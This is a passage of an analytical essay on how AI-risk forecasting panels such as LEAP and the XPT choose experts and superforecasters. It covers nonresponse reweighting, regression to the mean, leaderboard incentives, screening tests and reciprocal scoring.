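But reweighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the experts without ties to effective altruism are worried about AI, and they are twice as likely to join as the other half. They will make up two-thirds of the respondents in that group, and giving everyone in the group the same weight of 1.19 leaves that share unchanged. To correct the error, the organisers would need to know how worried the non-respondents were, which a publication record or staff page rarely shows.

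The same problem affects laboratory staff. Reweighting counts each staff member who replied as more than two people on the list. If those who agreed to join a public forecasting project think differently from their colleagues, reweighting will magnify the difference.

In LEAP's first three waves, reweighting hardly changed the results. For each forecast, the organisers compared the expert median with and without weights and divided the change by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. The median change was zero in every wave, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 20 percentage points, the largest change would be less than 8 points, and at least half of the changes would be under 2 points.

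One reason is that the four communities gave similar forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of communities (7.8%), compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. When groups largely agree, changing their shares of the panel has little effect on the overall median.

This is good evidence that differences in the recorded traits did not much distort LEAP's early results, which were about AI progress, scientific research and adoption. Ties to effective altruism may affect forecasts of whether AI will cause a mass catastrophe more than forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The check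 on the first three waves does not show whether reweighting would change those answers.

### Stricter criteria in a survey of economists

A later survey by some of the same researchers used more detailed criteria for experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists needed a PhD in economics or a related field and a job as an economist at an organisation based in an OECD country. They also needed at least 300 citations or a post at a top-100 institution.

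Economists in the AI group also needed a publication on the economics of AI. Under the organisers' definition, a paper on how AI affects wages would qualify, but one that only used machine learning to analyse data would not.

The organisers used an AI agent with web search to check thousands of people against such rules. An early version, which relied on an older model, screened some of the names before the invitations went out and may have misjudged some people. After the survey closed, the organisers used an improved version and information that human assistants had collected to decide who belonged in the final sample. The number of economists fell from 90 to 69, industry staff from 30 to 27 and policy researchers from 27 to 25.

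If organisers removed people who had already answered, readers would normally suspect them of dropping inconvenient forecasts. Written criteria make that suspicion easier to check, because an outsider could apply the same rules to the same people.

The criteria did not solve nonresponse. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour for a minimum of five hours and a maximum of ten. For industry staff, the organisers' two lists came to about 2,200 invitations before they removed duplicates, and 27 people gave usable responses. Superforecasters were again far more willing. Of the 54 contacted, 38 (70%) completed the survey, at $60 an hour.

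Famous economists were especially hard to recruit. The organisers wanted 50 well-known economists and invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, the members of the US Economic Experts Panel and 200 other leading authors. The final sample included two people from this group.

The economists who took part were less senior than those on the list. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list, and 10% had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 26%. They were also much more likely to be in Europe and less likely to be in North America (35%, compared with 55% of the list).

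Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but not by citations. They describe the effect on their results as minimal, but their more detailed account reports some larger changes. Reweighting made the forecasts of economic growth slightly to moderately more conservative. It made the forecasts of labour-force participation more extreme by a moderate to large amount, though the changes were still well within the range of uncertainty. Reweighting may therefore matter more elsewhere than the small changes in LEAP suggest. The industry and policy groups were too small to reweight, so the organisers present their answers as the views of the people who replied, not of their professions.

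### What citations and job titles show

Researchers can be highly cited for useful work without knowing much about the question at hand. LEAP's search for top-cited AI authors covered topics as varied as speech recognition, earthquake warnings and mineral prospecting. A leading author on earthquake warnings may know no more about where language models are heading than an attentive outsider does.

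A job title can indicate relevant knowledge. Someone who helps build a leading AI model may know what the next one can do months before the public does, which should help with a question about next year. It is less clear how much this helps with a question about 2050, because the answer will also depend on governments, markets and inventions that nobody is working on yet.

People can earn thousands of citations or a senior post without ever stating a probability and finding out whether it was a good one. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They also found that the wording of a question strongly affected the answers. They asked a random half of the respondents in which year machines would reach a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half how likely this was by a given year. The even-odds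 date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second's. Both groups had the same kinds of qualifications, so expertise did not protect them from this effect.

LEAP's more selective criteria did not prevent mistakes either. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

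The criteria make more sense given LEAP's stated purpose of recording what influential experts believe. A minister who will hear from some of these experts anyway will benefit from knowing what the typical expert thinks and how widely they disagree. Someone who wants the most accurate estimate of a distant risk needs evidence that highly cited or senior people forecast better than others. LEAP could provide some of that evidence for near-term questions, because its organisers have data on members' citations and jobs and will score their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of the expert communities as questions resolve.

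## What do superforecaster pools and leaderboards select for?

LEAP's organisers chose experts for their citations and jobs, and superforecasters for their past accuracy. The superforecasters showed most of that accuracy on questions about politics and economics that closed within months. A high rank on such questions reflects lasting skill, some luck and a lot of effort. Part of the original superforecasters' later record also came from working in teams after the researchers had picked them.

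### How the Good Judgment Project built its pool

The first superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, the research team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers that won the ACE tournament. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that 83% of participants were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training.

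*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports 482 resolved questions over ACE's four seasons, with between 85 and 147 in each. Half the questions closed within 82 days. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their forecasters. One question was whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within the next two months.

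Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their answers at any time. The project scored each forecast for every day that a question stayed open, carrying the last estimate forward until the forecaster changed it. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in their group, so people could not raise their rank just by avoiding hard questions.

At the end of each season, the top 2% of each experimental group became superforecasters. Some groups stated probabilities, and the project ranked their members by Brier score. Others traded with play money in prediction markets, where a contract's price serves as the probability of the event, and the project ranked them by earnings. Superforecasters then competed in a separate elite group and could attend workshops with their travel paid. They kept their status unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the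 ordinary crowd. By the fourth season, there were 261 superforecasters.

Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend this procedure to anyone with the resources, but point out that it does not suit a project whose questions take many years to resolve. Such a project has to recruit forecasters whom someone else has already tested on shorter questions.

### Did the skill last?

In a field of thousands, a few people will do well by luck alone. Mellers and colleagues looked for lasting differences among 743 people who had competed in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 predictions. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when participants had attempted an average of only 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores stayed an average of 0.54 standard deviations apart.

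Mellers and colleagues found that people who were accurate on one kind of question also tended to be accurate on others, whether the questions differed in region, answer format or how long they stayed open. This is good evidence that the rankings reflected a general skill and not just knowledge of, say, European debt. But the longest question in the study stayed open for only 418 days.

Estimates vary on how well one season's ranking predicts the next. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 among forecasters who stated probabilities and 0.20 among market traders. A trader can gain or lose a lot on one large bet, so luck probably affects earnings more than it affects Brier scores. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives 0.65 for all forecasters.

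The two lower figures exclude everyone who became a superforecaster. Removing the best performers narrows the range of skill, which usually lowers a correlation. The higher figure may be inflated because superforecasters worked under better conditions after their promotion. Without promotions or exclusions, the correlation would probably be between 0.38 and 0.65.

### Regression to the mean

People at the top of a ranking have usually been lucky as well as skilled. Their luck is unlikely to repeat, so their next scores will on average be closer to everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

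Suppose forecasters' scores follow a bell curve, with higher scores being better. The top 2% will average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean on the questions used to select them. If the measure's reliability is 0.5, half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from luck. The same people should then average 0.5 × 2.42, or 1.21, standard deviations above the mean on new questions. Their average falls because their good luck doesn't carry over, not because their skill has declined. A score of 1.21 still beats about 89% of the field.

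The table repeats the calculation for the correlations above.

| Correlation between seasons | Source of the figure | Expected average of the top 2% next season | Share of the field below that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Market traders, without superforecasters | 0.48 | 69% |
| 0.38 | Forecasters stating probabilities, without superforecasters | 0.92 | 82% |
| 0.50 | Worked example | 1.21 | 89% |
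| 0.65 | All forecasters, from Tetlock's book | 1.57 | 94% |

An organiser who invites the leaders of a single season should expect them to be good forecasters, but not to repeat their winning scores. A second season of results would help distinguish skill from luck.

The original superforecasters did better than this calculation predicts. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, although the researchers had expected their accuracy to decline. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Since the project let people keep the title, this presumably means that 70% stayed among the most accurate 2%. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish there again.

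Teamwork probably accounts for much of the difference. The project put its superforecasters in teams of 12 to 16, where they could share news and criticise one another's reasoning. It had also randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work in teams or alone, and those in teams were more accurate, so the benefit did not depend on being a superforecaster. Mellers says in The Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter* that letting superforecasters work together is "like a steroid injection". The 2015 paper on superforecasters concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created".

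An organiser who surveys superforecasters one at a time loses the benefit of teamwork. The XPT included team discussions, but LEAP surveys its forecasters individually, so the elite teams' record probably overstates how much better LEAP's superforecasters will be than other forecasters.

### What past accuracy adds to ability tests

Building a track record takes months, so it is worthwhile only if an organiser learns more from it than from a test. In IARPA's second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, one research team gave its volunteers 106 test items on reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people.

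The team then added each person's activity and accuracy on the first 80 questions to resolve, and tried to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Together, these measures and the tests explained between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy, depending on how the researchers adjusted for question difficulty and forecast timing. After 20 questions had resolved, past performance already predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

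In the second season the forecasters were paid online workers, few of whom had degrees. Tests and personal details explained 11% of the differences in accuracy, and adding performance on 200 questions raised this to between 41% and 53%. Track records therefore helped predict accuracy even among people who weren't well-educated enthusiasts. But both seasons used geopolitical questions that typically stayed open for two or three months.

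### Effort

A track record also reflects how hard someone is willing to work. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers chose how much forecasting to do. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their estimated skill did. People who made many forecasts were often revising old ones as news came in. Mellers and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasters spent longer on questions and updated more often.

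ACE's scoring rewarded forecasters for updating promptly. Suppose a question about an election stays open for 100 days and a decisive poll appears on day 40. A forecaster who sees the poll and updates that day gets credit for the better estimate over the last 60 days. Someone who forgets to log in is still scored on the old estimate. People therefore reached the top of the rankings partly because they habitually followed the news. That habit helps less with a single forecast about 2100, since little of this week's news bears on the answer.

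Willingness to spend time on a question should still help. LEAP's superforecasters spent about twice as long on each survey as its experts did, and a careful reader of background material might reach a better estimate than a specialist who answers from memory. The difference also makes the groups harder to compare, since an expert who spent as long might give a different forecast.

### Small elite crowds

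The best evidence for recruiting from a pool comes from ACE's fourth season, when small groups of superforecasters competed with ordinary crowds more than three times their size. Atanasov and colleagues compared the groups' combined forecasts on 136 questions, using a Brier scale from 0 to 2.

| System | Superforecasters | Their Brier score | Ordinary forecasters | Their Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
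| Teams stating probabilities | 139 | 0.156 | 430 | 0.203 |
| Prediction market | 122 | 0.173 | 404 | 0.215 |

The superforecasters scored about 21% better overall. Choosing better people made more difference than choosing between markets and teams, which were statistically tied. The simple average of forecasts from only two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, scored 0.176, compared with 0.228 for the simple average of all 430 ordinary forecasters (lower is better).

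The superforecasters' advantage came from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The two kinds of crowd were similarly well calibrated in the team format, but the superforecasters were slightly worse calibrated in the markets.

These results suggest that a panel of 60 or 70 superforecasters is large enough, and that adding hundreds of less accurate people would not improve it. But the superforecasters also had more opportunity to practise together, and many of them had chosen whether to join a team or a market. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of selection, practice and teamwork. Averaging also cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person, so if 30 superforecasters share a misunderstanding of how a technology develops, their average will be wrong too.

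### Later entrants and other elite groups

After ACE ended, new superforecasters qualified through Good Judgment Open, the company's public platform. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP's superforecasters include people from both ACE and the platform. They therefore earned the title in different years and against different competitors.

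Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares the professional pool with the platform's ordinary users. Because later forecasters have more information, the company compared the two groups' average scores on the same question and the same day. Across 16,358 such pairs, drawn from 53,001 forecasts by superforecasters and 92,155 by other users, the superforecasters scored better. Matching by day accounts for timing, but an open platform attracts many casual users, so beating their average does not show that the professionals are better than the platform's current leaders, the obvious alternative for an organiser.

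Metaculus, another public platform, has a group of Pro Forecasters. Its published criteria have included scores in the top 2% of its forecasters, at least 75 resolved questions and a year or more of experience. Candidates also need to have forecast in several subject areas and explained their reasoning in comments. These last requirements address weaknesses of a plain ranking, since a person can reach the top by specialising in one subject or without giving reasons that others can check.

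Samotsvety is a small private group of forecasters that became known for its results as a team on CSET Foretell, a platform run by a research centre at Georgetown University. It published estimates of AI risk in 2022. A team's record shows how well its members did together, so an organiser hiring one of them would also need to see that person's own scores.

Titles such as "top forecaster" are not always reliable. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that another team beat CSET Foretell's official "top forecaster" team with a relative Brier score four times better. This is one result from one platform, and one of the essay's authors was on the winning team, but it gives organisers a reason to ask for the scores behind a title and the number of questions they cover.

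### Prizes for rank

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty when forecasters want the best possible score. On a leaderboard, forecasters may care more about beating other people. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why competing for rank can reward exaggeration, and gives the Good Judgment Project's top-2% rule as an example of a prize for rank.

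Suppose Ann and Bob are competing for a prize that goes to whoever forecasts one question better. Ann thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, Bob wins if the event happens and Ann wins if it doesn't, so by her own estimate Ann has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens. Her expected Brier score gets worse by (0.95 − 0.80)², or 0.0225, but her estimated chance of winning rises from 20% to 80%.

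Some forecasters choose their entries to rank well. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then used them to search for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which need not be the most accurate one.

Competing on many questions makes this sort of gamble less attractive, because a few bad misses can ruin a season's average. A forecaster just below the cut-off still has a reason to take risks near the end of the season. In the Good Judgment Project, cash payments did not depend on accuracy, so the main rewards for a good score were the superforecaster title, the leaderboard and the workshops.

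Leaderboards can also favour forecasters who dismiss small risks. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. There is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them will happen, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every time will outrank one who correctly said 2%. The gap in Brier scores is tiny, so it would matter only in a close contest, but an organiser choosing people to judge extinction risks would want to avoid this bias.

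Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery for each question, in which forecasters who score better relative to the others are more likely to win. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, each person has the best chance of winning the prize by forecasting honestly, and with enough questions the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. With few questions, a less accurate forecaster can win by luck.

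### Who is in the pool

The Good Judgment Project paid people who forecast on at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for each later one, plus $100 for returning. Anyone aiming for the top 2% had to do far more work for the same money. This favoured people with spare time who enjoyed the task, and probably excluded many busy people who would have been good at it.

The group is still narrow. In the survey on AI and the economy that Karger and others ran in 2025 and 2026, about 95% of the 38 superforecasters were men and 45% were 55 or older. Almost nine in ten of the AI industry and policy staff in the same survey were under 45. People with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things, and high average accuracy on past questions would not reveal an oversight that matters only for new ones.

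Some credentials are also old. Anyone who qualified through ACE and has not competed since earned the title at least 11 years ago. Their judgment may have improved or declined, and their knowledge of technology may be out of date. An organiser could check by asking for recent scores, which active forecasters should have.

Organisers do not always choose superforecasters at random from the pool. The economics survey had detailed rules for finding economists, but its organisers reached superforecasters through connections from earlier work. People who enjoyed previous projects and know the researchers may be more diligent than the rest of the pool, and they may already have discussed the same risks with the same people. Good Judgment knows who its professional members are, so a future project could ask the company for a random sample of them.

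### The questions they were good at

The events in ACE were geopolitical, economic and military, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that they typically resolved within 12 months. Good results on hundreds of varied questions make it more plausible that the skill extends to other subjects, but do not show that it extends to inventions or to events decades away. AI Impacts notes both limits in its advice on forecasting AI, but adds that the habits of good forecasters are not specific to politics.

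A leaderboard also rewards close attention to how a question will resolve, which is not always the same as understanding its subject. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed that the institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

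In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?"). Under the two-year rule, the institute can't recognise it before September 2028. Mayland's 2% was therefore a sensible answer to LEAP's question as worded, but a reader who took it as the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2027 would have been badly misled.

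The median superforecaster had given 20.5% for 2030, and the median expert 20.4%. That date leaves time for the institute to recognise a solution. Mayland's estimate was about twice as high, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought other forecasters might have missed the statement or given more weight to the institute's rules.

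## Can people be screened before any outcome is known?

Superforecasters have months of resolved questions on record, but most domain experts have never had a forecast scored. To compare candidates before a panel starts, an organiser can replace the track record with a short test of the abilities that accurate forecasters tend to have, or with a score for how closely each candidate's forecasts agree with those of other forecasters. Either method can give results within days or weeks, but researchers have checked both mainly against events that were only weeks or months away.

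### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* combines reasoning problems with forecasts of real events. Some problems test whether candidates use base rates, or how often something happens in similar cases. In others, candidates revise a probability after seeing new evidence. The test also covers denominator neglect, the mistake of treating 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. In the forecasting part, candidates give five increasing numbers for an uncertain quantity (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). For next month's oil price, these might run from a figure almost certainly too low to one almost certainly too high.

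In the researchers' validation, the test explained 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The tests and personal details in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had explained only 14%. Part of the improvement probably comes from the test's real forecasts, which amount to a very short track record. In earlier results from the same project, the reasoning problems alone explained about 40% of the variance, and the whole test more than 60%. Candidates spend an hour on the test, but the full score isn't available until the real forecasts resolve, which took a month or more.

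The top 20% of candidates were about as accurate as superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, so an organiser who set the cutoff there would turn away a third of them. The earlier results also suggested that the test was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best, so it may work better with a low cutoff than as a way to choose an elite.

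An hour is still a lot to ask of a busy scientist. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) shortens the process with a method also used in the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. Researchers first give a set of tests to a large sample to learn how difficult each one is and how well it separates people of different ability. For later candidates, a computer estimates ability after each test and picks the remaining test that should make the estimate most precise. For example, someone who has struggled with easy tests will not get a hard one.

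Merkle and colleagues first gave 170 Facebook users 13 kinds of cognitive test and 15 forecasting questions on subjects such as economics, politics and entertainment. In a second study of more than 1,000 people, scores on the selected tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy. The method assumes that a single number can describe each person's ability, which Merkle and colleagues call "surely incorrect" but useful for prediction. If long-range questions require abilities that short-range ones do not, a number based on short-range questions will not measure those abilities.

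### Scoring questions that are still open

Organisers can also save time by scoring forecasts before the questions close, using the crowd's average forecast as the probability of each event. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 25% chance and a candidate gives it 15%. The candidate's Brier score will be (0.15 − 1)², or 0.7225, if the event happens and 0.15², or 0.0225, if it does not. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225, or 0.1975.

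Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, tested this kind of screening on 175 people who forecast the same events in five rounds in 2020. Most of the events, such as the US presidential election, were less than three months away. People's average expected scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual Brier scores. Expected scores on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as actual scores did. The main benefit was filtering out people who made large errors.

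Crowd forecasts can even measure a candidate's skill better than outcomes do. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a candidate who says 90% will outscore one who says 70% whenever it happens, which is most of the time. A crowd forecast of 68% would favour the better candidate immediately. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* demonstrates this effect in simulations. In its study of 894 people, comparisons with peers measured skill more efficiently than outcomes did. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, also aim to find good forecasters sooner. But the comparison is only as reliable as the crowd's forecast. If the crowd had said 88%, the overconfident candidate would have scored better.

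No panel on existential risk or AI appears to have used a short test to decide whom to admit. LEAP's organisers presumably know about the Forecasting Proficiency Test, because several of its developers are affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute. But an organiser has little reason to turn volunteers away when only 7% of the experts on a list take part. It would be more practical to offer the test to members after they join and see whether high scorers give different forecasts.

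### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring is a stricter test of agreement than closeness to an ordinary crowd. The organiser splits accurate forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose two teams are forecasting the chance of some catastrophe by 2100. Each person's prize is $100, minus $1 for each squared percentage point between their forecast and the other team's median. Maria, a member of one team, could answer 10% after a quick web search, or she could spend an evening on the evidence, time she values at $30, and arrive at 2%.

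Maria does best by doing the research only if she expects the other team to do it too. If she expects them to research the question and also reach 2%, the evening's work earns her $100, or $70 after its $30 cost, while the quick answer of 10% would be eight points off and earn $36. If she expects them to settle for 10%, the quick answer earns $100, while the careful one earns $36, or $6 after the cost of the work.

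In game theory, both situations are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own forecast. Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper on the method illustrates the problem with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these would win. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, 500 million becomes the only answer that can win, as long as everyone who does the modelling reaches the same figure.

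This argument is weaker when the target is a median. One diligent person in a team of 12 has little effect on its median, so Maria must believe most of the other team will do the work. That is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with strong records and reputations to protect. The newsletter post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer should become that point.

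Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. Each forecaster chooses an amount of effort, *e*, and receives an independent signal about the true answer, θ. The signal is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then submits a forecast, *f*, and receives a utility of

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

Here *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(*e*) is the cost of effort. Because all the signals are right on average, a forecaster's own signal is their best guess at both the truth and the average forecast, so their best strategy is to report it honestly.

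The prize also encourages effort. In a large group of honest forecasters, each person's expected loss is (α + π)/*e* + C(*e*). If the effort term C(*e*) is *e*²/2, the loss is smallest when *e*³ = α + π. A forecaster with α = 1 and no prize chooses an effort of 1. A prize of π = 7 raises this to 2, which halves the variance of the signal.

### Mistakes that both teams share

The model assumes that people's errors are independent and cancel out. Suppose the true risk is 1%, but both teams have relied on the same flawed study and believe it is 10%. Both medians will be 10%, and everyone who reports that figure will receive the full $100. If Maria notices the flaw and reports 1%, she will be nine points from the other team's median and receive $19, so she would earn more by reporting a number she knows is wrong. Convincing her own teammates would not help her, because her payment depends on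 the other team.

Karger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one forecaster finds a useful article in an obscure language, and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. The chances are also not independent if everyone reads the same sources, as people who follow a small field like existential risk may well do.

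### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues first tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate than ordinary scoring. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, share prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third was a control group, whose prizes went to people drawn at random.

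Karger and colleagues measured errors relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used the full range of values people considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

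This is good evidence that predicting a skilled group can motivate people as well as predicting events does. It is weaker evidence about distant risks, because the questions closed within a month and participants could look up recent figures for most of them. The superforecasters they were trying to match also turned out to be more accurate than any other group, whereas nobody knows whether the target group's forecasts of extinction by 2100 are any good.

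A second study used the two-team design on questions whose answers can't be observed. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83).

They were much less successful at forecasting the death toll. Their combined median, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual toll was nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by late September. The teams also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that US authorities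 imposed. Even so, the study shows that skilled forecasters can agree about policies while badly misjudging the situation those policies are meant to improve.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%. No outcome can reveal such a difference on a question about extinction, so an organiser may want to ask for people's own beliefs separately, as the XPT did.

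### Proposals for long-range questions

In their 2022 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Karger and colleagues propose pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal one. For example, forecasters would say what they expect in 2040 and also predict the other team's median forecast. The report also suggests using reciprocal scoring to choose questions, judge explanations and rank policies for reducing risk.

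The authors hoped that quick feedback on the second task would make people more careful about distant events. To illustrate, they multiplied short-term accuracy by *d* raised to the square root of the number of years ahead. They assumed that *d* would be 0.75 with ordinary scoring and 0.9 with reciprocal scoring, and they present both values as guesses. Forecasters looking 25 years ahead would then keep 0.75⁵, or 24%, of their short-term accuracy with ordinary scoring and 0.9⁵, or 59%, with reciprocal scoring.

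They call agreement a "silver-standard" measure and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict measurable events. They suggest, for example, testing whether forecasters' predictions of each other's forecasts in one year help to predict events in the next year or two. A long-horizon panel could run that test without waiting until 2100, but a good result would be evidence only about those few years.

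### Did the best predictors of others judge the risks better?

XPT participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters and experts, two groups with recognisable leanings, rather than those of a randomly chosen team much like their own. According to the 2022 report, reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters rely on stereotypes of the other group. Someone who knew that superforecasters tend to doubt that AI will wipe out humanity could have predicted their median forecast quite well without studying AI.

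The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One explanation is that they had better judgment. People who predict others' views well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, and understanding several points of view may help them weigh the evidence.

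People with low risk estimates may also look better at predicting others' estimates without being more skilled, because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 2% and two participants give their own beliefs as their predictions of it. One believes 0.5% and misses by 1.5 points, while the other believes 20% and misses by 18. A prediction can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high, so scoring by distance in percentage points tends to favor people with low estimates, whatever the true risk.

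The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They may have been projecting their own views, but poor judgment could also explain the error. People who correctly predicted the forecasts of a group they disagreed with would be more informative, because projection could not explain their success. An example would be superforecasters who gave low estimates but knew how high the experts' would be. If they also gave lower estimates than equally sceptical colleagues who misread the experts, the case for skill would be stronger. The published finding shows that people with lower estimates were closer to the panel's typical opinion, but not that they were closer to the truth.

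### Questions that the panel will settle itself

LEAP has also used the panel's opinion in questions about whole scenarios, which no single statistic could settle. It asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each of the "slow," "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes every human software engineer.

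Members will vote after seeing what has happened, so these questions are less circular than questions about members' current opinions. But the verdict will depend on who is left on the panel by then, and the regular surveys are due to end in 2028. Members will also be judging their own forecasts, and someone who publicly predicted slow progress may be reluctant to conclude that it was rapid.

The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute at first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. In November 2025, a reader on the EA Forum objected that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, and that the share of people who will vote for something is not the probability that it will win. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

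The same answer can therefore reflect very different beliefs. One expert might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that the whole panel votes for the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another might give the same answer despite being almost certain that progress will be moderate, because they expect 23% of the panel to vote for the rapid scenario anyway.

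The institute agreed to correct the first problem. Later, after the blogger titotal had also taken up the issue, the institute rewrote the result as a predicted share of the panel's votes. The new wording is accurate but harder to use, because a policymaker cannot turn the 23% back into a probability. An organiser could ask for both a scenario's expected share of the votes and the chance that it will win the most votes.

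### Checking forecasts for consistency

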